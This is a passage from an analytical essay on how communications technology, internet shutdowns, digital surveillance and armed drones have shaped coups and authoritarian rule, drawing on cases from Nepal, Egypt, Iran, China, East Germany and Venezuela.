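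In the oddest of the successful coups, soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025 and stopped the announcement of election results. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló broke the news himself, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026). He could reach the outside world during the coup and, whatever his motive, used that access to confirm the plotters' claim to have taken power. The opposition and outside observers suspected him of arranging the coup to avoid defeat, which he denies. If they are right, it began as irregular retention of power. Yet in October 2026 the junta announced that conditions were not safe enough for him to return and stand for president, and it purged his allies. The generals may have double-crossed him, or there may never have been a deal. The junta had promised elections for 6 December 2026 but has postponed them indefinitely.

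### Protest can help plotters too

The forecast assumed that better information mostly hurts plotters. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, a 2014 paper by Brett Allen Casper and Scott Tyson, had already given a reason to doubt this. In its mathematical model, citizens decide whether to protest and elites decide whether to attempt a coup, but neither group knows how strong the ruler is. A large protest pools what many citizens privately believe about him. Because the protest is public, each officer also knows that the others have seen it, so officers react more strongly than the information alone would justify.

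The model implies that protests should help plotters more where the press is free, because the turnout of well-informed citizens better reflects the ruler's weakness. Casper and Tyson tested this by combining a long-running international archive of political events with the Center for Systemic Peace's list of coups. Protests were associated with a higher probability of a coup attempt, and the effect was larger where the media were freer. It did not grow evenly with press freedom. *Popular protests, coups and information flows*, from The Journalist's Resource, quotes the finding that the change in the effect is "almost four times bigger" between a partly free and a fully free press.

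These are correlations across countries, and free media may simply record more protests. Countries with a free press also differ from others in many ways that affect coups. But Madagascar's coup in October 2025 followed the model closely. Weeks of youth protests had shown how weak the president was, and then an elite army unit posted a video on social media urging other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot. The unit took power within days.

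*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* describes the same trade-off from the ruler's side. In its model, a free press makes it easier for people to turn on a bad ruler, but it can also bring out crowds to reinstate a ruler removed by palace plotters. Turks who came out to keep their president in office used much the same phones as Malagasy protesters who wanted theirs gone.

### Authority on the second channel

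A second channel weakens a coup's claim to have already won, because officers can hear someone contradict it and know that others can hear it too. But the contradiction has to come from someone undecided soldiers might obey. De Gaulle and Juan Carlos had formal command of the troops they addressed, and Yeltsin and Erdoğan had won elections and were visibly free. In Seoul, members of parliament had the legal power to end martial law. The thousands of citizens who could film soldiers had no such authority, and their videos mattered most when they showed people responding to someone who did.

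In June 2024, General Juan José Zúñiga's armoured vehicle rammed the door of Bolivia's old presidential palace, and President Luis Arce confronted him in the entrance on live television. Arce then swore in new commanders, also on camera, and the new army chief ordered the troops back to barracks. The coup attempt lasted about three hours.

Legal authority did not keep President Mohamed Bazoum of Niger in power in 2023. Bazoum, who had won an election two years earlier, posted from detention that Nigeriens would defend their democratic gains, and his foreign minister went on French television to call for resistance. No Nigerien unit moved to free him. A month later Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video from house arrest asking friends abroad to "make noise". The video spread worldwide within hours, and it showed Gabonese officers that the president was a prisoner.

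## Internet shutdowns

An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut to people's access, either to the whole internet or to particular services such as WhatsApp. Rulers order most shutdowns, but coup plotters have ordered them too. Both hope to prevent phone calls and live streams like those that helped defeat the plotters in Turkey and Yoon in South Korea. In Gabon, Ali Bongo's government cut the internet on the evening of the election. The soldiers who overthrew him restored it four days later, which is partly why his video could spread.

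### How a government cuts a network

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, many of them owned by private companies. A government that wants to cut access usually orders the network operators to do it, and sometimes sends soldiers to enforce the order. Operators can cut access in several ways, and Iran has tried most of them.

Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If it withdraws those announcements, or routes, other networks can no longer find a path to it. Iran relied mainly on this method during protests in November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks with a public route fell from 85% to 55%. In 2026 most routes stayed up, so Iran still looked online to anyone abroad who checked only the routes, but equipment at the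 national gateway silently discarded the traffic.

A government can also restrict only part of the internet. During the protests of September 2022, Iran switched off mobile data at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all, but left fixed lines running. IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, explains this in *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* as a way to limit economic and political damage. In 2025 Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram, Signal and YouTube. It also slowed all traffic from 9 a.m. to midnight for two months, according to Rosson and Anthonio (2026) in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, the annual count by the campaign group Access Now.

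Shutdowns are easier where traffic passes through few gateways and the state controls the operators. Most of Iran's foreign traffic goes through one state company, and a research institute runs the only other main gateway. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the government also controls every major operator in one way or another. In January 2026 the number of machines visible from abroad fell by 99% on the state telecom network, 96% on commercial providers' networks and 94% on mobile networks. Companies acting separately would probably not have produced such similar drops.

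In Iran, a handful of engineers may be enough to shut down the internet, and none of them has to face a crowd. A ruler needs far more people to clear protesters from a square, although a shutdown alone doesn't clear one. In a country with dozens of private links abroad, dozens of companies would have to obey a shutdown order.

### Nepal, 2005

On the morning of 1 February 2005, King Gyanendra of Nepal announced on radio and television that he had dismissed the government and taken power himself. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *A country silenced* (2005) reports that telephones went dead almost as soon as he finished speaking. The army shut down all six internet providers. Soldiers had already gone into newspaper offices and radio stations.

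Three days later, nart (2005) reported in *Nepal*, a post on the OpenNet Initiative's website, that 278 of the 578 Nepali web domains tested were unreachable. Those that still worked were on servers abroad. RAOnline (2005) noted that phone lines were working again by 6 February, but long-distance calls and the internet were not. Acharya, a Nepali journalist, remembers the cut lasting for weeks in *Internet Freedom*.

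This self-coup is the first clear case of a ruler using a national internet shutdown to take or keep power. NSRC's *Connectivity Providers Database* dates Nepal's full internet connection to 18 July 1995, which gives a lag of ten years, or 11 if counted from the first commercial email service in 1994. The worldwide lag is 16 years, because an American company, The World, began selling internet access to the public in 1989. Governments probably blocked particular websites before they cut off whole countries. Opposition sites in Belarus became unreachable on election day in September 2001, and if that was deliberate, the worldwide lag for any kind of shutdown falls to 12 years.

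The internet cut can't have mattered much inside Nepal, where 0.2% of people were online in 2000 and 2.2% in 2010, according to APNIC's *NPSeries* (2018). Losing the telephones and the news on FM radio affected far more people. The king said he needed more freedom to fight Maoist rebels, but his censorship left the rebels, who had their own illegal transmitters, as the only source of radio news in parts of the countryside.

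On 18 February, the national Democracy Day, the government cut the phones again to stop protests. Misra (2005), in *Nepal cuts phone lines to thwart protests*, reported that few people in the capital answered the call to demonstrate. The cut may have helped keep turnout low, but many of the politicians who would have led the protests were also under arrest. In April 2006, weeks of mass demonstrations forced the king to restore parliament, even though his government had again switched off mobile phones. Nepal abolished the monarchy two years later.

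### Egypt, Myanmar and Iran

| Shutdown | Length | Reach | What happened to the ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, January 2011 | About 5 days | Nearly all networks | Resigned 9 days after service returned |
| Myanmar, from February 2021 | Nightly for over 2 months, with longer cuts to mobile data | National, later mostly local | Junta stayed |
| Iran, January 2026 | About 17 days | About 92 million people | Regime stayed |
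| Iran, February–May 2026 | 87 days | National | Regime stayed |

*Chocolatine* (2019), a paper introducing a method for detecting internet outages, dates President Hosni Mubarak's order to shut down Egypt's internet to 25 January 2011, the first day of mass protest. The government blocked Twitter that day, but the general shutdown came early on 28 January, when the main operators withdrew the routes that let other networks reach theirs, all within about half an hour. Mobile calls also stopped for about a day. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Only about a quarter of Egyptians used the internet at the time. The crowds kept growing, and the army declined to fire on them. Internet service returned on 2 February, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

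In Myanmar, the coup plotters themselves cut the network. Soldiers disrupted phones and the internet in the early hours of 1 February 2021 as they arrested the elected leaders, so Aung San Suu Kyi could not appeal to the public by phone as Erdoğan had. When protests grew, the junta cut off almost the whole country for about a day. From mid-February it switched the internet off every night, and in mid-March it stopped mobile data, which most people relied on, around the clock for weeks. The protests continued until soldiers had killed hundreds of people, and much of the opposition then took up arms. Later shutdowns have mostly been local and tied to the fighting. Rosson and Anthonio counted 95 in 2025, the most of any country, although foreign actors were responsible for some of them and resistance forces have also restricted access.

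Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025. On the evening of 8 January 2026, internet traffic in and out of the country fell almost to zero in a little over two hours. An estimated 92 million people were cut off (Prakash, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). At first the government even took down the domestic network it had built to keep banks and ministries running during a shutdown.

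Aceto and colleagues date the end of the January shutdown to 18 January, when a little traffic briefly returned. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date it to 25 January, which fits the measurements better. Even then, only approved services worked normally, and traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. By 12 February, a rights group had confirmed 7,002 killings and was investigating more than 11,730 other cases.

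The second Iranian shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) dates its end to 26 May. At its worst, about 1% of the usual number of machines were visible from abroad. NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation, treats the two shutdowns as separate decisions made under different pressures. That seems right, because the January shutdown was part of the forcible suppression of protest, and so of irregular retention, while the second was mainly a wartime measure.

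The outcomes seem to have depended more on what the soldiers did than on the shutdowns. Egypt's generals let Mubarak fall, while the forces in Myanmar and Iran went on killing protesters. Egypt's shutdown was also much shorter, but it is hard to see how another week offline would have changed the generals' decision.

Satellite internet may make shutdowns less effective. On 30 September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister of communications, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink terminals became common, the state would have to cut the electricity instead. Governments have already started shutting down satellite internet too. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such shutdowns in 2025, up from four in 2024.

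### How often, and on which days

Access Now and its partners recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, compared with 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, at 125 (40%). Protests and political instability accounted for 64 (20%) and elections for 12 (4%). Six shutdowns were counted in both of those groups, so the combined total is 70 (22%). Eleven were meant to stop cheating in school exams.

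The count of 313 shutdowns has no category for coups. Of the three countries that had coup attempts in 2025, only Guinea-Bissau appears in the count, with one shutdown, so at most one of the 313 was a direct part of a coup attempt.

Internet shutdowns are much more likely on the day of a coup than on other days. Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues (2023), in *Destination Unreachable*, separated deliberate national shutdowns from accidental outages and compared the days on which they happened. The study covered 155 countries from January 2018 to August 2021, according to Lantern's summary. A shutdown was about 9 times as likely on a day with protests, 16 times as likely on an election day and roughly 300 times as likely on the day of a coup. Accidental outages were no more common on those days.

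The data contain 219 shutdowns in about 207,000 country-days, so the average chance of a shutdown in a country on any one day was about 0.1%. The chance was roughly one in three on the day of a coup, about 300 times the average, compared with under 2% on an election day and about 1% on a day with protests. These are rough estimates, and the one for coups is based on very few events.

Access Now's totals can't be compared with those of Bischof and colleagues because the two sources count different things. Access Now includes blocks on single apps and treats a whole exam season as one shutdown, so the six exam shutdowns it recorded in Iraq in 2025 covered 36 separate national disruptions. Bischof and colleagues counted only national shutdowns.

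### Effects on protest and on killing

Internet shutdowns can push people into the streets. Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist who studied Cairo in 2011, argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves, and that protests spread from Tahrir Square across the city, which stretched the police. But the shutdown began on 28 January, a Friday for which organisers had called large marches after prayers, so the crowds might have spread out anyway.

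Jan Rydzak matched India's many internet shutdowns of 2016 with records of thousands of protests. He found more violent protest during shutdowns, while the results for peaceful protest were mixed. He argues that riots need much less coordination than marches. If he is right, a shutdown can replace peaceful protests, which are the hardest for a government to repress, with violent ones that give it an excuse to shoot protesters.

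The best-known study of internet shutdowns and state violence is by Anita Gohdes, who summarised it in Good Authority. She compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed significantly more people during outages. The increase began shortly before the network went down and was largest where government and opposition forces were fighting. Gohdes concludes that the government cut the internet to disrupt its opponents' communications during offensives.

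Another possible motive for the shutdowns was to hide massacres, so Gohdes also estimated how many deaths nobody had recorded. The method relies on the overlap between lists that different groups compile. Suppose one list has 100 names, another has 80, and 40 names are on both. The first list includes half of the people on the second. If the groups worked independently, it probably includes about half of all the dead, which makes the true total about 200. The two lists together name 140 people, so about 60 deaths went unrecorded. Gohdes found no systematic change in the unrecorded share on days without internet, so either the government wasn't trying to hide killings this way or the attempt failed.

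People in Myanmar have also learned to expect attacks when communications are shut down. An aid worker in Tamu township, quoted by Rosson and Anthonio, said residents take cover as soon as their phones lose signal because air strikes tend to follow.

In a later study, Gohdes sorted killings in Syria into targeted and untargeted ones. Areas with better internet access had more targeted killing, and areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. This suggests that a shutdown has a drawback for the ruler, who can no longer monitor the people he has cut off.

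### Shutdowns by rulers already in danger

The weakness of all these comparisons is that governments choose when to cut the network. GNET's *Manipulating Access to Communication Technology* (2022) gives this as its reason for avoiding causal claims about shutdowns and terrorist violence. A ruler who orders a shutdown usually thinks he is in trouble, and may well be right. A shutdown, like the capture of a radio station, may therefore be a result of how the conflict is going rather than a cause.

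The bias can even hide a benefit to the ruler. Suppose governments cut the internet in 80 of 100 severe crises and 20 of 100 mild ones. In a severe crisis, the ruler falls 40% of the time without a shutdown and 30% with one. In a mild crisis, the ruler falls 10% of the time without a shutdown and 5% with one. Shutdowns help rulers in both kinds of crisis, but 25 of the 100 rulers who cut the internet fall, compared with 16 of the 100 who didn't. Someone who compared these totals without accounting for severity would conclude that shutdowns bring rulers down.

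Gohdes's main finding holds up fairly well against this objection, because she set out to explain why the Syrian government cut the network when it did. The objection is more serious for the findings on protest. Indian officials may have cut access where they expected riots, in which case the riots would have happened anyway.

Accidental outages may offer a way round the problem, since nobody chooses when they happen. The data that Bischof and colleagues used include 714 accidental outages in 150 countries, and these outages don't cluster on days of protest. Researchers could check whether protests already under way shrank when a cable broke. However, accidental outages tend to be shorter than shutdowns, and few will have coincided with a large protest.

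Individual cases so far show only that a shutdown is not enough to save a ruler. The government of Burkina Faso cut mobile internet several times between November 2021 and January 2022 as unrest grew, according to African Arguments' *Burkina Faso's battle for the airwaves*. The cuts were very unpopular and did not stop soldiers from plotting in their barracks. The army overthrew President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré that January, and the new rulers restored the internet by the second day. This pleased the public and gave the soldiers a larger audience for their announcement on state television.

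## Surveillance from paper files to face recognition

Most authoritarian governments leave the internet on most of the time and monitor it to find opponents and stop them before they organise. In an interview with Cheung (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei called this "preventive repression". Secret police used paper files for this for decades before they had computers.

### The Stasi

East Germany founded its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, in February 1950. By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff and some 174,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people, or roughly one staff member or informer for every 62 inhabitants. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) cite a similar figure of one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, China would need about 21 million spies. They note that most dictatorships could never build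 an organisation like the Stasi.

A Stasi officer who looked up a name found a card with a registration number. He then had to look up that number in a second index to learn what kind of file existed and which department held it. The system protected informers' identities but made every search slow. The files covered people's friends, jobs, debts and marriages. From the 1970s officers used this knowledge for what they called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. They spread rumours, blocked careers and turned the members of a group against one another until it broke up. This avoided a trial that Western journalists could report.

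The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in 1989. On 1 June it told the party leadership that East Germany had about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom formed a hard core. Two of the parties formed that autumn chose leaders who turned out to be informers.

But the Stasi's methods were suited to controlling a few thousand activists, and by October the government faced far larger numbers of ordinary citizens. Tens of thousands had already left through Hungary. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. A file on every marcher would not have helped the local commanders, because by then they could stop the march only by shooting. They asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time and held their men back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

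In June 1953 the young Stasi failed to foresee a national uprising, and Soviet tanks put it down. In 1989 the Stasi was much better informed, but Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Soldiers' willingness to shoot probably mattered more to the government's survival than the quality of its information.

### How computers changed the work

The Stasi usually had to send somebody to watch or listen. Phones, bank cards and websites now record what people do even when no one is investigating them. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes how China's police collect and use such records through the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system. The police put identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. Their software also searches forums and social media for keywords.

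The police then link the records through local Golden Shield databases, which hold residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and household members, and connect to similar databases across the country. Police can find the author of an anonymous post by matching an internet address to a resident.

Linking records can hurt people even without cameras or sophisticated software. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It distributed the list across the bureaucracy in a simple program called Maisanta. Xu cites research showing that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

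Computers can also alert the police automatically. The Chinese system has a second database of people whom the police consider a threat to stability. If a petitioner in this database buys a train ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the police in his home district, who send officers to stop him. A local official in Sichuan described this to Xu in 2015. To do the same, the Stasi would have needed a clerk with a list at every ticket office.

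Face recognition extends these alarms to people who have not shown a card. The software turns a face on video into a set of numbers, compares it with stored photographs and alerts the police if the match is close enough. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan a million faces a day, including 1,000 that belong to people on a watchlist. If the software catches 90% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, the police get 900 correct alerts and about 999 false ones. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the false alerts drop to about 100. Small gains in accuracy can therefore save the police a lot of wasted work.

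Fewer people can therefore carry out more precise arrests. In Egypt, according to Frantz and colleagues, the government put software on dissidents' phones that revealed their messages, locations and contacts, and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. Digital surveillance may also do less damage to society than using neighbours as informers. For *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu (2020) ran a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less harm to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy.

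China still uses human watchers, and Pei argues that the party's human networks contribute more to its political control than face recognition and location tracking do.

### The first political uses

| Technology | Country | In service from | Earliest political use found | Lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet monitoring | China | 1995 at the earliest | Arrest of Lin Hai, 1998 | At most 3 |
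| Internet monitoring | Iran | Mid-1990s at the earliest | Arrest of a blogger, 2003 | At most about 8 |
| Police face recognition | China | 2013 or earlier | Xinjiang, 2017 | About 4 |
| Police face recognition | Russia | 2017 | Arrest in Moscow's metro, 2019 | 2 |

Police rarely announce when they begin monitoring the internet, so the dates for China and Iran are those when the public first got access. Police in Shanghai arrested Lin Hai, a software entrepreneur, in March 1998 for giving 30,000 email addresses to a dissident newsletter. China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield in 1998 but did not begin operating it until 2003, and it finished the first phase in 2005.

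When Iran arrested the blogger Sina Motallebi in April 2003, the authorities needed to do little more than read his website. Six years later, during mass protests over a disputed election, they also used protesters' own online photographs and videos to identify people for arrest. Russia has required internet providers to give its security service direct access to their traffic since about 2000, but outsiders don't know when the service first used that access against the opposition.

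The first date for face recognition in China is 2013, but it comes from a set of government contracts that begins that year, so police may have had the technology earlier. They used it at checkpoints in Xinjiang during the mass detention of Uyghurs that began in 2017, though some might call that the persecution of a minority rather than a way of keeping power. In a clearer case, in November 2022, police traced people who had joined protests against Covid lockdowns, reportedly using phone locations and face recognition. The lag from 2013 to that case is nine years.

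In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police arrested him a week later, and a court fined him. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour and accepted that the police had used face recognition.

The worldwide lag is much longer, because the London borough of Newham connected face recognition to its street cameras in 1998, 19 years before the campaign in Xinjiang. The short lags within China and Russia are not very surprising, since security agencies often buy surveillance systems to watch their own citizens, whereas armies bought tanks to fight other armies.

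### Arrests and unrest in China

Xu argues that people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them, so it can't tell committed opponents from people who only grumble. If it can't find the organisers, it has to keep everyone fairly content with public services. With better information, it can arrest the organisers instead.

In an example with invented numbers, keeping a town quiet with better schools and pensions costs 100, while jailing its organisers costs 40. If the police jail the wrong people, a protest follows that costs another 150. If *p* is the chance that they jail the right people, jailing costs 40 + 150(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than the cost of welfare once *p* passes 60%.

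To test this, Xu used data on about 2,860 Chinese counties. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the two groups, a method that removes any fixed differences between them. Counties in the early prefectures raised their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6% relative to the rest, depending on the statistical model. These figures exclude most of the cost of the Golden Shield, because the central government paid for it. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early counties. The shortfall in social spending was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so that extra spending alone doesn't explain it.

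Political detentions also rose where China's government installed street cameras. Between 2008 and 2012 it completed camera systems in about 660 pilot counties, which Xu matched with records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017. Detentions were rare, averaging 0.13 per county each year, but the pilot counties had about 0.1 more than the others, nearly double the rate. The result held without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the difference had disappeared, perhaps because police had already jailed most of the activists or because people had learned to hide.

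The study provides fairly convincing evidence that surveillance led to more arrests. However, the early prefectures were identified by the awards the Ministry of Public Security gave them for good work, so their police may have been growing stronger for other reasons. The detention records also include only cases that human rights groups heard about.

More arrests do not necessarily lead to fewer protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of face recognition on unrest. They collected nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 between public security agencies and face-recognition companies. One municipal police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system required to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers combined the contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014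 to 2020.

Police bought more face recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest. Departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

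The effect of these purchases on later unrest is harder to measure, because places prone to unrest buy more. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets. In prefectures whose police already had one standard deviation more face recognition, weather that usually goes with unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did software that banks, hospitals and schools had bought. These two findings make it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

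This is the best available evidence that face recognition suppresses unrest, but the estimates are imprecise, and the main one is statistically significant only by a loose standard. About a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests and the rest were demands and threats, although the researchers found similar results for each type. Governments that watch people closely may also be better at keeping unrest out of the news. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

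### Do these governments last longer?

Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of six practices: monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, filtering the internet, shutting down the internet, and replacing popular platforms with state-controlled ones. Only the first is clearly surveillance, so the results are at best indirect evidence about surveillance.

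When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of any protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points, compared with an average chance of 58%. Rises in digital repression also coincided with more torture and political killing, so rulers seem to have used the new methods alongside the old ones. This is consistent with Gohdes's finding that killings in Syria were more targeted where people had better internet access.

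The results for survival are weaker. The study covers 41 collapses of dictatorships, an annual rate of just under 4%. Across dictatorships, a score one point higher went with an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, but the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When the researchers looked at changes within each dictatorship over time, the effect was close to zero.

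These results could appear simply because secure governments buy more surveillance. China, North Korea and Saudi Arabia all had durable governments before they had the internet, and they could afford or organise controls that a weaker government could not. Other rulers tighten their controls because they are in trouble, which would hide any benefit from the controls. Frantz and colleagues link a rise in digital repression in Cambodia to a fall in protests from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government also used force against protesters, so it is hard to say which caused the fall.

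A newer index, Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026), covers 2004 to 2024 and measures governments' use of digital repression separately from their capacity for it. The extra years should allow a better test of survival in power. Daminov compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that capacity is a poor guide to use, because some technologically advanced regimes seldom use covert repression while some backward ones use it often.

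*Political Revolution and Social Communication Technologies* (Kent and Lee, 2017), a master's thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that countries with more mobile phones had fewer democratic revolutions. It defines a democratic revolution as a gain of at least five points within three years on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Between 1980 and 2015, the estimated chance of such a revolution fell by roughly 75% as phone subscriptions rose from 0 to 150 per 100 people. Kent and Lee suggest that governments use phones to control the population, or that movements organised by phone are too loose to replace a government.

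The thesis has no measure of surveillance, so the first explanation is speculation. Its definition also leaves out rulers who fall without much change in the political system, and it counts only Tunisia among the Arab Spring countries. A bigger problem is that the model accounts for income, population density, urbanisation and type of government, but not for the year. Many countries became democracies around 1990, when hardly anyone had a mobile phone, and fewer did so after phones had spread, so the apparent effect of phones may only reflect the date. Kent and Lee also estimated missing phone figures from neighbouring years.

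Even good surveillance can't make soldiers obey. The Tunisian government that fell in 2011 had the third-highest average score on Frantz and colleagues' index, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled after about a month of protests, when the army would not save him. Sudan and Bangladesh also scored high, but Sudan's generals removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, and Bangladesh's army would not fire on crowds to keep Sheikh Hasina in office in August 2024. Iran's security forces did obey in January 2026, and the government survived.

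### Exaggerated claims

Surveillance companies and the police who buy from them have an interest in making the products sound better than they are. Police in Tampa, Florida, gave up a street face recognition system in 2003 after it had led to no arrests in two years. At a 2017 football final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts from the police's face recognition system were wrong. The software has improved a great deal since then, but a contract for a system still doesn't prove that it works or that anyone acts on its alerts.

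This matters for *AI-tocracy*, which measures purchases rather than use. Beraja and colleagues answer that departments buying face recognition also bought cameras and changed whom they hired, which would be expensive if the purchases were only for show. A poor system may also frighten people who believe that it works, so the seller's exaggeration can help the ruler, at least until enough people find out.

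### Watching officers

Most of this evidence is about surveillance of the public, but coups come from inside the state. The evidence that surveillance prevents coups is thin, and hardly any of it concerns digital systems.

The most direct study, *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews 2022), examines political officers in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. These officers are loyalists whom a ruler places in army units to report signs of disloyalty. Mozambique introduced them in 1978, three years after a failed coup attempt, and then went more than 40 years without another. Across the full sample, dictatorships with political officers had fewer coup attempts, but the officers did little to defeat attempts that had begun. Matthews explains that they are scattered across many units and report upwards, so they can't fight together if a plot takes them by surprise.

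Political officers live with the soldiers they watch, and it isn't clear that software could replace them. Plotters can leave their phones at home and talk in person, and street cameras reveal little about what colonels say in the officers' mess. Frantz and colleagues note that governments can use digital tools to monitor their own officials, but their example is China's tracking of online complaints about local corruption. Xu suggests that rulers who can arrest organisers early will depend less on the army, which should make a military takeover less likely, but does not test the idea.

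According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9% of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. This decline doesn't prove that digital surveillance prevents coups either, because coup attempts were already falling well before it spread. Dongmo's *La surveillance, un instrument d’évitement de l’intrusion militaire dans le champ politique* studies how Cameroon's government watches its army, and treats this surveillance as one of several strategies that work in combination. It would be hard to tell from one country how much each strategy contributes.

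Turkish officials say that the movement behind the coup attempt of 2016 used a messaging app called ByLock, and that Turkey had penetrated the app months earlier. But the warning came from an army major who walked into the intelligence agency's headquarters on the afternoon of the attempt. The government later used its list of ByLock users to arrest tens of thousands of people. Digital surveillance seems to have been much more useful for the purge than for preventing the coup.

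The people who run surveillance can also turn against the ruler, as the head of the KGB did in Moscow in 1991. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee. Seven weeks later Chun Doo-hwan, the general in charge of watching the army for disloyalty, arrested the army's chief of staff and took control of the armed forces. That night his staff listened in on loyal generals' phone calls and persuaded units coming to the generals' aid to turn back.

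## Armed drones

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon. Its operators fly it by remote control, sometimes from another country, and watch the target through its cameras. Large military drones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, take off from a runway, fire missiles or drop guided bombs, and return to base. Some armed groups have attached explosives to commercial drones, which are much smaller and made for jobs like filming. Commercial drones cost far less and need no runway, but they carry little and usually stay within a few kilometres of the operator. Armies also buy one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets and work more like missiles.

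### From one country to more than fifty

The United States tested an armed version of its Predator drone in early 2001 and used it in Afghanistan before the end of the year, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list of countries that have large armed drones. That makes 2001 the fielding date. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) uses an equivalent definition and dates the first armed drone to 1995, when the United States introduced the Predator, but the early Predators carried only cameras. The US Navy also flew small drone helicopters armed with torpedoes in the 1960s, though it soon gave them up. Counting them would add almost forty years to the lags measured from 2001.

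Armed drones spread slowly at first. Fortune (2016) reported that ten or more countries had them fifteen years after the Predator. Drone Wars UK's *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022) counted 26 countries with large armed drones in May 2022, and the November 2026 list has 54. Both lists include doubtful cases. Four of the 26 may not have had working drones, and Somalia may only host drones that Turkish forces fly. Even so, the number has roughly doubled in four and a half years. Türkiye alone has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021.

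Hariri and Wingender found that states adopted earlier weapons about three or four years sooner if a neighbour had adopted them within ten years of their introduction. They left armed drones out because these had only begun to spread, but West Africa seems to fit the pattern. Burkina Faso received TB2s in April and May 2022, Niger in May and Togo that summer, and Mali announced its own in December. Chad confirmed in July 2023 that it had Turkish Anka drones. Soldiers have taken power in four of these five countries since 2020. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) reports that African states have bought 1,959 military drones since 1980, more than half of them since 2020, though that total must include many unarmed drones.

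### Caracas, August 2018

On 4 August 2018 an explosion interrupted President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as he spoke at a National Guard parade. His bodyguards rushed to shield him and the soldiers scattered. The government said drones had attacked him. Firefighters said a gas canister had blown up in a nearby flat, and some people suspected Maduro of staging the attack as an excuse for a purge.

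Videos that appeared the next day mostly settled what had happened. Bellingcat's *Did Drones Attack Maduro in Caracas?* (2018) matched them to streets and buildings around the parade. One shows a six-rotor commercial drone exploding in the air while Maduro's speech can be heard. Another shows a similar drone falling beside the building where the fire broke out, 400 metres from the stage. The second explosion came about 14 seconds after the first. David Smilde, a Venezuela specialist at WOLA (2018), thought the attack too amateurish for the government to have staged.

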